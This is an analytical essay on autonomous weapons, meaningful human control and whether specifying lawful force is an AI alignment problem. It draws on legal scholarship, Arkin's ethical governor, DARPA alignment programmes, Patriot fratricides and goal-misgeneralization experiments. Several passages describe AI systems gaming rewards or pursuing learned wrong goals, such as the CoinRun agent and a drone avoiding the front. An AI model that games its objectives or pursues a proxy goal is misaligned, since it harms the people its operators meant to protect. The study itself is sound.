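In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three jobs for the human controller from the reasons people give for wanting control. The controller must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction doesn't turn into an attack on civilians. He must make it possible to hold someone accountable if the weapon's actions break the law. He must also ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, including those of enemy soldiers.

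The last job rests on human dignity. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that someone facing a machine cannot appeal to a shared humanity with the attacker. Better software might make the fail-safe unnecessary, but it could never do this job, because the objection is to the absence of a person, however few mistakes the machine makes. A reader who is unconvinced by the dignity argument will have less reason to think that control requires more than good behaviour from the weapon.

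Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that one rule can suit every weapon. They adapt a scale of human control by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and make its two strictest levels the default. States could agree on exceptions, depending on the mission, its location and how the weapon works.

| Level | Who does what | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Default |
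| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Default |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people already chose during planning; attacks on people only in structured settings without civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Purely defensive systems, such as Israel's Iron Dome against rockets |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks according to a mission set at activation, with no further human part | No exception proposed |

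Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, move it back towards levels 1 and 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini also want weapons that can explain their targeting in terms an operator understands, but they concede that current methods can't do this well for neural networks. Producing such explanations requires the same research as AI alignment does, whatever one thinks about tracing.

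### Control in advance

Wood defends weapons at level 5. He argues that people can control a weapon beforehand by limiting what it can do. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this "prior control", in contrast to "real-time control".

Some of the limits are physical. A drone that carries one grenade can't bring down a large building, and a drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Others restrict where and when the weapon is used. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to distinguish a tank from a car, but can't distinguish a tank from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They could also narrow the target description by requiring a match from several sensors, raising the confidence level required for an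 attack, or loading a list of markings that identify things it must never strike.

Wood borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. He thinks only the policy loop matters for control, so a human in the firing loop can have less control than one who launches a weapon and leaves. A weapon extends its user's will, as a grenade does, if the user understands it and has set suitable limits. But a soldier who approves whatever targets a program recommends may have handed over his will, even though he makes every final decision, because people tend to trust such recommendations too much.

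Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders decide in advance by writing an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to choose. Commanders would first practise with the weapon in simulations that slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones until people can follow them. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous weapons are predictable enough for this.

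Critics usually reply that limits set beforehand fail when the situation changes. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this argument against the Dutch government's position, which locates human control in the planning stage. They argue that a state owes civilians constant care, but after launch none of its people can act on that duty. Loitering weapons make this worse, because the conditions that justified the launch may no longer hold by the time the weapon finds a target. Roff and Moyes likewise say that a commander becomes less able to predict outcomes as a weapon operates over a larger area and for longer.

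Wood answers that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. But they have far more time to change while a drone circles all night. Suppose rain is forecast and a farmer decides to harvest in the dark. The ban on daytime launches was based on a prediction that farmers would work during the day, so it doesn't protect this one. Wood could say that the commander still controlled the weapon and had taken a known risk, while Amoroso and Tamburrini could say that the commander lost control when the farmer started his engine. They disagree partly about whether one must control the weapon or the outcome, and Wood explicitly says that nobody fully controls outcomes.

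In practice they may differ little. Wood thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also assumes that users act in good faith. His restrictions resemble capability control. The doubts about using capability control against a superintelligence hardly apply here, because a small battery limits a drone's range in a way the drone can't circumvent.

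### Whether the standard adds anything to the law

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, wrote in a personal capacity for the Modern War Institute that the standard adds little. The law of armed conflict requires weapons to comply with its rules but doesn't explicitly require human control. If a weapon passes a legal review, she sees little reason to think that control is a separate legal duty.

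She examines the three elements of Article 36's original proposal. The first is adequate information about the target and the likely effects, which attackers already have to obtain. The second is a positive human act to start each attack, which would remove the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive. The third is accountability, which she says comes after the event and has no effect on how the weapon performs.

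The objection is strongest against the demand for information. It is weaker against the demand for a positive human act, because a rule that removed the main advantage of autonomous weapons would certainly add to the law. On accountability, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that a person who knows he will be held accountable for a weapon has a reason to check it first.

Campaigners partly agree with Trabucco. Article 36 (2014) says that existing law already implies human control over when, where and how people use weapons, and wants states to make this explicit before autonomy erodes it. Roff and Moyes explain how this could happen. The treaty duty to take precautions falls on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that a person must exercise judgment for each attack. But if lawyers came to regard a week of strikes across a province as a single attack, a commander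 could comply by exercising judgment only once. Without a separate requirement of human control, complying with the law might come to require very little human judgment.

Trabucco does not oppose human control, but she wants to look for it over the whole life of a weapon, in its design and in the planning of a campaign as well as at the moment of attack. She points out that even the display matters, because an operator may react differently to a 95 per cent chance that the target is an enemy than to a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't. If her legal argument is correct, it would bring the weapons problem closer to alignment, because the remaining legal question would be whether the machine's behaviour conforms to a set of rules, regardless of who was watching.

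### Two opposite cases

A hypothetical weapon attacks only lawful targets, stops when they surrender, and would obey the law of war in any situation it might meet. Nobody supervises it or can recall it, and the army that launched it doesn't know how it works. The weapon is aligned with the law and, if the law contains the relevant reasons, it tracks them. But it fails the tracing condition because nobody understands it. It also fails Roff and Moyes's conditions, and no human performs any of Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles. Wood requires competence, so he would presumably also say that its users don't control it. On Trabucco's reading of the law, the weapon might still be legal.

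The example assumes that the weapon never makes a mistake, which no real commander could know. If commanders could be sure how the weapon would behave, they would have one less reason to supervise it. The argument from dignity would still apply, and so would the objection that nobody had taken responsibility for the killing.

Imagine a weapon that reliably does exactly what its operator tells it. The operator is well trained, watches it constantly and can stop it at any moment. He orders it to kill everyone in a village, and it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the law to carry out an unlawful attack. They conclude that the case satisfies both tracking and tracing. It satisfies tracking because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad, and tracing because the commander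 is plainly culpable. They accept that meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's fail-safe is no help to the villagers, because it protects them from the machine and the danger comes from the man. (Whether the weapon should refuse such an order depends on whom it ought to serve.)

According to the strongest version of the claim, control of a weapon fails when the weapon does something its operators don't intend. That is one way for control to fail, and it is an alignment problem in the broad sense. But the case of the law-abiding weapon shows that control can be missing even when the weapon does what its operators intend. In the massacre case, the operator has complete control of an aligned weapon and uses it to commit a massacre. An army that solved the alignment problem, so that its weapons did what their operators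 want, would therefore have met only one condition of control, and meeting the others would still not guarantee lawful conduct.

A defender of the claim might answer that the system to be aligned is the whole organisation, including its officers, training and courts as well as its machines. Tracing would then be a property of the aligned system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to this view when they treat the weapon as part of a larger human mechanism. But "alignment" would then cover a great deal that AI researchers don't study. In the case of the careful programmers and the overconfident commanders, the army could close the responsibility gap by training the commanders, without changing the weapon.

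## Whether a lawful target can be specified

Even an army with well-trained officers and good courts has to tell its weapon what to attack. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the AI Alignment Problem*, the legal researchers Hartridge and Walker-Munro (2025) locate the alignment problem in this step. They see the challenge as making sure that a weapon kills only the right people and destroys only the right objects.

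According to the argument that weapon control is an alignment problem, a weapon that picks its own targets needs a goal, which its makers intend to be lawful and militarily sensible force. Nobody can state that goal completely, so the makers give the weapon a proxy, such as "vehicles that look like this tank". Sooner or later, the weapon attacks something that fits the proxy but isn't a lawful target.

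Few people would dispute the start of this argument. Even the Harpy has a goal in this sense, which is to hit radars that are switched on. Some armies don't intend to use force lawfully, but their targets, such as "everyone in the village", are easier to specify. People mostly disagree about whether lawful force is really that hard to specify, and whether a carefully used weapon would ever encounter a case its makers left out.

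Hartridge and Walker-Munro explain the difficulty through objective functions, the formulas whose value a learning system tries to raise. Good goals are hard to specify, and an intelligent system can pursue a bad one. For example, a weapon might be very good at finding vehicles when its only goal is to destroy as many as possible. They also discuss what this means for testing and why solutions that look simple may not work. One reason is that testers usually compare a weapon's behaviour with its specification. If the designers left surrendering tank crews out of the specification, the testers may overlook them too, and the weapon will pass. States have a duty to respect the law of war and ensure respect for it, but a legal review that relied on such a test could approve a weapon with a bad goal.

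The article started from a US Air Force colonel's story about a drone that attacked its operator. The podcast Law and the Future of War recounts the story and that he later called it a thought experiment. The argument about specification doesn't depend on the story, and Colijn and Podar (2025), of the campaign group Encode Justice, make a similar argument about weapons that score well on their metrics without doing what was intended.

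Benjamin Zeskind, a US Army lawyer, uses an example from video games in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* (2025), a review of a popular book on machine learning. A learning program failed to score any points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must do many things right before earning any. Designers can help such a program by also rewarding it for staying alive, but it may then collect that reward by standing in a safe spot forever. A drone rewarded for returning undamaged might likewise learn to avoid the front.

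### Where the law resists a formula

Some rules of war are easy to program. For example, a weapon can store a map of hospitals and be set not to strike them. The rules about people are harder to program, because they depend on what someone is doing, what he intends and what he is still able to do.

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. A program that looks for raised hands or a white flag might spare a man who has raised his arm to throw a grenade, and kill one who has thrown away his rifle and is lying face down in a trench. The protocol also protects fighters too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they don't fight on or try to escape. From above, it is hard to tell whether a wounded man is crawling towards help or towards his gun.

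Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it afterwards. A farmer who fires a mortar in the morning is a lawful target while he does so, but usually not while he ploughs that afternoon, unless he has in effect joined an armed group. Armies already use proxies to judge who is taking part. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) discusses American "signature strikes", attacks on people whose names the attackers didn't know but whose behaviour fitted a pattern associated with militants. Human beings chose those targets, so the problem with proxies existed before autonomous weapons.

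The ban on excessive harm is the hardest to formalise because it requires attackers to compare expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, and the law provides no common unit for the two. Zeskind points out that two attacks could share every visible fact, yet one could be proportionate and the other excessive because of information that nobody can observe on the battlefield. Programmers would therefore have to code the context as well as the law, and somebody would have to decide whose values and legal interpretation to use.

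A machine might still learn the rules from examples. Nobody can write down a complete rule for recognising a truck, but classifiers learn to do it from labelled pictures. That works because people agree on which pictures show trucks, and because the pictures contain enough information to decide. Experienced lawyers may disagree about whether harm is excessive, and a picture leaves out some of the facts that decide it. So this part of the goal is hard to convey by example as well as by rule. Surrender is probably easier, since people agree about most surrenders and a classifier could learn to recognise the common ones.

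The same contrast supports the Future of Life Institute's suspicion that it is much easier to build weapons that use force effectively than weapons that use it lawfully. Engineers can automatically score a simulated attack by whether it destroys the tank, and repeat it a million times. To score its lawfulness, they may need a lawyer who knows the context. But the gap looks so large partly because the comparison defines effectiveness narrowly. Militarily sensible force is also hard to specify. A program can easily score whether a strike destroyed a bridge, but the strike was a military mistake if the commander needs that bridge next week.

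Zeskind emphasizes the commander's role. A commander's guidance arrives in phone calls, emails, meetings and formal documents, and it may change every day. A single sentence in a call may amount to an order. Programmers would have to capture the commander's intent, turn it into code, test it, collect experts' comments and test again before the guidance went out of date. Zeskind asks which steps the army would skip or rush if there wasn't enough time.

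This argument is weaker against language models than against systems that need new code for each change of plan, because a language model can process the commander's email directly. But somebody still has to check that the model interpreted the email as the commander intended, and a misinterpretation may be harder to find than a coding error.

### A threshold for attacking

Suppose that designers reduce the whole question to one probability. The weapon's software estimates the probability $p$ that a target is lawful. A correct strike brings a benefit $B$, a wrong strike has a cost $C$, and holding fire counts as zero. On average, attacking is then worth

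$$pB - (1-p)C,$$

which is better than holding fire only if

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good, then $C = 20B$ and the threshold is 20/21, or 95.2 per cent. Of 21 strikes at this probability, about 20 would hit lawful targets and one would not, and the harm from that one would cancel the benefit of the rest. Someone who puts the ratio at 5 gets a threshold of 83.3 per cent, and someone who puts it at 100 gets 99.0 per cent.

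Choosing a ratio means making a moral judgment about how much military gain justifies the risk of killing the wrong person, and calculation can't determine which ratio is right. Once somebody has made that judgment for them, the engineers can compute the threshold to any precision.

The formula also leaves out the harm that holding fire can do. If an enemy rocket launcher that escapes will kill friendly soldiers, sparing a lawful target does harm, $M$, and the threshold falls to $C/(B+C+M)$. With $C = 20B$ and $M = 4B$, the threshold is 80 per cent. A commander who worries about his own troops and a villager who lives beside the launcher could accept the same formula but disagree about the values of $B$, $C$ and $M$.

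Worse, a large enough benefit would permit attacks on people who are probably civilians. In the original formula, if the benefit of a correct strike is four times the harm of a mistake, the threshold for firing is a 20 per cent probability that the person is a lawful target. But the 1977 protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The designers could add a minimum probability below which the weapon never fires, but somebody would have to choose it.

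Zeskind would object to using a number at all. Lawyers are reluctant to put a figure on "probable cause" in criminal cases, and he thinks they should be just as reluctant to let a weapon apply one. The certainty a commander needs comes from experience and judgment, and the United States has avoided committing itself to fixed criteria in order to stay flexible. That may be prudent, but soldiers who fire when they aren't sure are also acting on some threshold, even if it is unwritten. Writing it down would at least let critics argue with it.

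### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech made an early attempt to build the law into a weapon, with funding from the US Army. Their "ethical governor", which they demonstrated in simulation in 2009, takes its name from the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains, it is a separate module that can veto an attack. It works in five steps:

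1. The weapon's ordinary software finds a possible target and proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns the sensor data into statements, such as "the target is in the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It accepts an identification only if the software's certainty exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Those from the law of war are permanent, and changing them takes the permission of two people. Those from the rules of engagement (a commander's orders about when to use force) apply to one mission. If the attack would breach any prohibition, the governor vetoes it.
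4. It checks whether the rules of engagement oblige the weapon to attack. If they don't, it holds fire.
5. It searches through the available weapons and release points for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to others. If even the best combination does too much harm for a target of that priority, it vetoes the attack.

In one demonstration, a simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

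The cemetery case depends on a proxy, because the prohibition protected the place and would not have covered the same soldiers at a funeral in an open field. The governor used a table of five target priorities and four levels of collateral damage to determine whether harm was excessive. The table allowed no collateral damage for a target of the lowest priority and any of the four levels for one of the highest. Arkin's team described the values as purely hypothetical. Using the governor in a war would require replacing them, which is the same task as choosing the ratio of $C$ to $B$.

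*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportional. At that point, Arkin's governor computes the smallest harm among the options and checks it against a table. This doesn't settle whether an attack is proportional, because the least harmful way to destroy a convoy can still be excessive.

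Another criticism concerns the second step. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that a weapon has to classify a situation before it can apply any coded rule, and that even people find this extremely hard where fighters wear no uniforms. Arkin's team openly assumed that accurate identification would one day be possible. But much of the law's difficulty lies in that identification, because the governor takes "combatant" as an input, so the farmer with the mortar must be classified as a combatant or not before any rule applies.

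Bellaby asks which ethics a designer should program. Kant's absolute prohibitions, a utilitarian weighing of harms and benefits, and just war theory give different criteria, and agreement on a few basic principles is not enough to write a program. Arkin's governor combines two of these approaches by applying absolute vetoes first and then minimising casualties. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) constructs scenarios, based on the trolley problem, in which a machine provably can't meet the standards its makers set. The first of these involve contradictory goals, which no soldier could satisfy either, so they show a problem with the standards more than with the machine.

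Arkin called his first steps on the project "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). He later told the technology writer Hyman that he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design. He wanted robots that would behave better than human soldiers, who sometimes commit abuses under the stress of combat. This is a lower standard than perfect obedience to the law.

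The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller defends a similar standard in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), which challenges the view that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. If he is right, designers needn't specify lawful force completely, and a proxy that produces fewer unlawful deaths than soldiers do would be an improvement. This reply is strong where people can agree on what counts as an error, as when a weapon hits a marked ambulance. It is less helpful with proportionality, because people would need to agree on how to count errors before they could compare the error rates of machines and soldiers.

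Designers could also give a weapon a narrower goal. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "minimally-just autonomy", which uses AI to prevent attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who signal surrender. These exceptions are far easier to state than the whole law. But a target is not lawful just because it has no red cross or white flag, so a person still has to establish that it is lawful.

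### Matching trusted decision-makers

Engineers normally test an AI system against answers that people have already agreed on. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tried another method for difficult decisions on which people don't agree. Its In the Moment programme (DARPA, 2022) measures how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of human decision-makers whom others trust.

The programme began with battlefield medicine rather than targeting, and its algorithms had to make decisions such as which casualty to treat first. DARPA (2023) divided the work among several teams. Some identified and measured the attributes that distinguish one human decision-maker from another, and others built algorithms to match those attributes. The contractor CACI designed the evaluation, which tested whether a match makes people willing to delegate decisions.

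*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu et al., 2024) tests whether a language model can make decisions that match a requested attribute. Each scenario gives some background, a question and several possible answers, and each answer has a label for a high or low level of an attribute such as risk aversion. The researchers chose the attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. If they ask for a highly risk-averse decision-maker, the model is correct when it picks the answer with that label. The triage software in *ALIGN* (2025) adjusts a language model by giving it a written description of the attribute it should show, without retraining it. One of its settings is "moral desert", the idea that what people deserve should affect how they are treated.

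*DecisionFlow* (2025) uses the same test with six attributes at two levels each, which makes twelve targets. One target is low fairness, so a model can get a high alignment score by making unfair decisions on request. The test therefore measures how well people can steer a model, not whether its decisions are good. In Gabriel's terms, this is closer to alignment with a person's instructions or preferences than to alignment with values.

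Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that its algorithms matched human decision-makers on several attributes in the first phase, did better than unadjusted models and earned higher ratings for trust. Kitware is one of the contractors, so it is describing its own work, but the evaluator's findings are similar. McVay's *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation from CACI, lists among the results that alignment predicts trust, and that alignment on several attributes at once predicts delegation. The second phase began in April 2025 and has extended the work to cybersecurity, where, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), people have to balance keeping data secret against keeping it accurate and available.

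If the results hold up, they suggest a way around Zeskind's problem of coding a commander's intent, since researchers changed a model's priorities by changing a paragraph of text. But an officer's trust in a machine doesn't show that it acts lawfully. A reckless officer might most trust a machine that is also reckless, because it decides as he would. Applying the method to weapons would mean asking whether a particular officer would think the harm excessive, instead of whether it is excessive. The officer's opinion is easier to test for, but it is a good guide only if he has good judgment.

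Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, deals directly with autonomous weapons. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for benchmarks that would measure how ethically difficult a planned use of autonomy is and how ready a system is for it. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares these benchmarks with the "technology readiness levels" that engineers have used since the 1970s. A scale of ethical difficulty would have to rate a crowded market as more difficult than an empty desert, and much of the remaining disagreement about specification is over how far armies can limit autonomous weapons to places with few civilians.

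### Tanks in an empty desert

A weapon that attacks only tanks in an uninhabited desert seems to need only the ability to recognise tanks, not a theory of value. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, describes a weapon like this in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The Ukrainian weapons that can finish an attack despite jamming may carry a library of permitted targets. Engineers can read through such a library and test the weapon on every entry. On this view, the supposed alignment problem is an ordinary problem of recognition.

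That is right about the desert, but only because people have already made the difficult judgments. They decided that anything tank-shaped there would almost certainly belong to the enemy, and that an explosion would be unlikely to hurt a bystander. In the language of the gridworld puzzles, the stated reward and the designers' true score agree in the desert, so a weapon that pursues one also achieves the other. Worley's definition of alignment applies to a given set of outcomes, and the commanders have made that set very small. If they send the same weapon to a farming village with the same software, its goal will no longer be adequate. Confining the weapon makes its goal safe, and the limits that Wood wants commanders to set in advance work the same way.

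Even in the desert, an enemy tank should not always be attacked. The crew may climb out with their hands up, or the attacker's own side may have captured the tank. A weapon that recognises only tanks can't respond to either situation, though a human gunner several kilometres away might not notice in time either.

The law gives commanders a reason to limit where autonomous weapons operate. It forbids "indiscriminate" attacks, including those with weapons that the user can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user can't limit as the law requires. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* infers that a seriously unpredictable weapon would have trouble meeting this rule. A commander can often make such a weapon more predictable by choosing where it flies.

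But confinement gives up some of what armies want from autonomy. Zeskind mentions "opboxes", which limit a weapon to operating within a set area, and asks at what point such restrictions would defeat the purpose of having the weapon. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow calls a weapon "autonomous" only if it is complex enough that some uncertainty remains about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. The tank-hunter in the desert may barely meet that definition. A weapon that has to find fighters in a town would meet it easily, and its designers would have to specify much more of the law.

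Giving a weapon a short list of targets doesn't limit where it is used. The drone that Russian operators sent to the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was apparently searching for propane tanks, which are about as easy to specify as military tanks in a desert. But the operators used it in a city, where people live and take shelter next to propane tanks.

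## Wrong goals and ordinary malfunctions

Even if lawful force is hard to specify, that may not be why weapons go wrong. Investigators usually find more ordinary causes, such as a dead power supply, a sensor reading that fits two different objects, or conditions the weapon's makers hadn't planned for. If most failures are like this, controlling a weapon mainly means making it reliable, and alignment research has little to add.

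One way to tell a wrong goal from a mistaken belief is to ask whether correct information would have changed what the machine did. If a gun fires at a friendly aircraft because its computer has labelled the aircraft a missile, the gun would have held fire if somebody had corrected the label, whereas a gun with the wrong goal would have fired even with the correct label.

### The Patriot shootdowns

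In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British inquiry's findings.

The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by how they flew and by their failure to reply to an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, covered types from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The aircraft gave no IFF reply, and the crew, who had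 about a minute to decide, fired.

The Patriot crew could have waited, and the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what was in the air, and they didn't have the codes for one of the IFF modes. Another, encrypted mode was working at the battery but apparently not in the Tornado, where the IFF power supply had probably failed without any warning in the cockpit. According to FlightGlobal, a separate report by US Central Command found that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defence" and within the rules.

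The Patriot's goal was right, and correct information would have saved the aircraft. The inquiry concluded that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. But people had written the classification criteria as a proxy for "enemy missile", and the Tornado met them. The inquiry said the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Cove, an Australian Army website, draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. A defender of the alignment claim could fairly call this a specification failure, although the faulty specification covered how to recognise a target, not what to do with one.

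On 2 April another Patriot killed an American pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that in these two incidents the Patriots had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Its full report is secret, and it warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. In a third incident, an American pilot with the right goal made the same kind of mistake in reverse, firing on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

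### The drone boat

On 23 June 2025 the US Navy was testing self-driving boats at Channel Islands Harbor in California. Support boats were towing the drone boats out to sea, with the drone boats' engines in neutral and their autonomy software off. One drone boat accelerated while still tied to its towboat, crossed back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The drone boat then turned back and sped towards the towboat. Another captain put his boat in the way, and a third boat picked up the captain who had been thrown overboard.

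This account comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). According to Manson, the autonomy software had somehow switched on. It had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, even though the boat was roped to the towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take over. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock. Afterwards, the boats got a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

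Other accounts differ slightly. A Navy spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* also blamed an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it. According to TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering*, an anonymous source told Reuters that human error had combined with software failures, including poor communication between the boat's systems and the autonomy software. The source gave a similar explanation for a crash a few weeks later, when a drone boat hit a stalled one and vaulted over its deck.

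*AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) calls the boat a "rogue drone" that escaped human control for three minutes. Nobody could control it, but "rogue" suggests that it had an aim of its own, and the reported cause is somebody's slip on the dock.

But correct information might not have helped. If the rule covered all objects, the software would have steered away from the towboat even after identifying it. The rule suited open water but not a boat under tow, just as the tank-hunter suited only its desert. The boat's charge back towards the towboat is harder to explain, because it broke the 80-metre rule. Manson says the reasons remain unclear.

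### Few combatants, many civilians

Even a weapon with the right goal and no faults can produce terrible results if lawful targets are rare. During the 30 days of the 2003 war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles and mistakenly attacked two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the error rate per flight was very low, but if those were all the engagements, two of the eleven targets that Patriots fired at were friendly. The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill people.

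The arithmetic is worse for a weapon that looks for fighters in a town. Take 1,000 people, of whom 2 per cent are combatants, and a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time about combatants and equally often about civilians. It flags 19 of the 20 combatants. It also flags 5 per cent of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people it flags, only 19 are combatants:

$$P(\text{combatant} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 28\%.$$

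If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a correct one is good, at least 95.2 per cent of the people the classifier flags must be combatants. To meet that threshold in this town, it could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 1,000, instead of one in 20. In a trench where 90 per cent of the people are combatants, the original classifier would meet the threshold, because 99.4 per cent of those it flagged would be combatants.

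A weapon could also check each target again before attacking. If the second check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, 88 per cent of the people flagged twice would be combatants, and a third such check would raise the figure above 99 per cent. But a classifier that has mistaken a farmer's spade for a rifle will probably make the same mistake again. A second check helps much more if it is done by a different kind of sensor or by a person who has time to think.

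The weapon in this example has the right goal, attacking only combatants, and its classifier is as accurate as its makers promised. An army that let it attack everyone it flagged in the town would still kill more civilians than combatants. This supports the critics of the alignment claim, since the army could fix the problem with a better classifier or by using the weapon somewhere else, without changing its goal.

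### The agent that ran past the coin

Some AI systems do fail because they have learned the wrong goal. The best-known demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), which used a video game called CoinRun. In the game, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters and earns a reward only for reaching a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers trained an agent on many computer-generated levels of this kind until it was good at collecting coins, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

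The agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles competently, so it had not lost its skills. The stated reward was correct throughout, but the agent seemed to have learned a goal such as "get to the end", which had earned the same reward in training as "get the coin". Moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, so that the two goals no longer always earned the same reward, greatly reduced the problem.

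Other experiments found the same pattern. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues, describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too and kept losing points.

An objection is that the CoinRun agent may never have learned to recognise coins, in which case its failure is closer to misperception. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines the network of a related agent, which had trained in mazes with a piece of cheese in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels in the network that tracked where the cheese was, and could partly steer the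 agent by altering them. So the maze agent had information about the cheese but did not always act on it. The experiment also suggests that a trained system may not have a single goal that could be right or wrong.

### Looking for a wrong goal in a weapon

The Patriot's classification criteria could not have gone wrong in this way, because people had programmed them, but a trained drone might. Engineers might reward a drone in simulation for destroying enemy command vehicles, but accidentally always place the command vehicle third in its column. In the field, the drone might then attack whatever is third, including an ambulance. If it does so consistently, in clear light and with good aim, and its software correctly labels the vehicle an ambulance, it has probably learned the wrong goal. If the software instead labels the ambulance a command vehicle, the drone has misperceived it.

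When a drone consists of a classifier and an instruction to fly at whatever the classifier finds, engineers can check the label the classifier gave the target. Even then, misperception and a wrong goal can overlap. A classifier that sees whole columns may learn to output "command vehicle" for anything in third place. The label is wrong, so this is misperception, but it has the same cause as the coin agent's behaviour, since two things that always occurred together in training later occurred separately. If a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands, there may be no label to check. The engineers know only that the drone hit an ambulance, which they would expect under either explanation.

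Testers can try to separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time, as Langosco's team did with the coin. They could put the command vehicle first and the ambulance third. But engineers who failed to vary the order in training may not think to vary it in testing. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 features of a scene that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations.

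Repeating the same kind of test doesn't solve this. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes wrong attacks in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, testers need $n$ encounters without a wrong attack, where

$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05,$$

which works out at about 3,000. The calculation assumes that the test encounters are a fair sample of the real ones. The CoinRun agent could have done well on any number of levels with the coin at the end.

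### Predictability and the user

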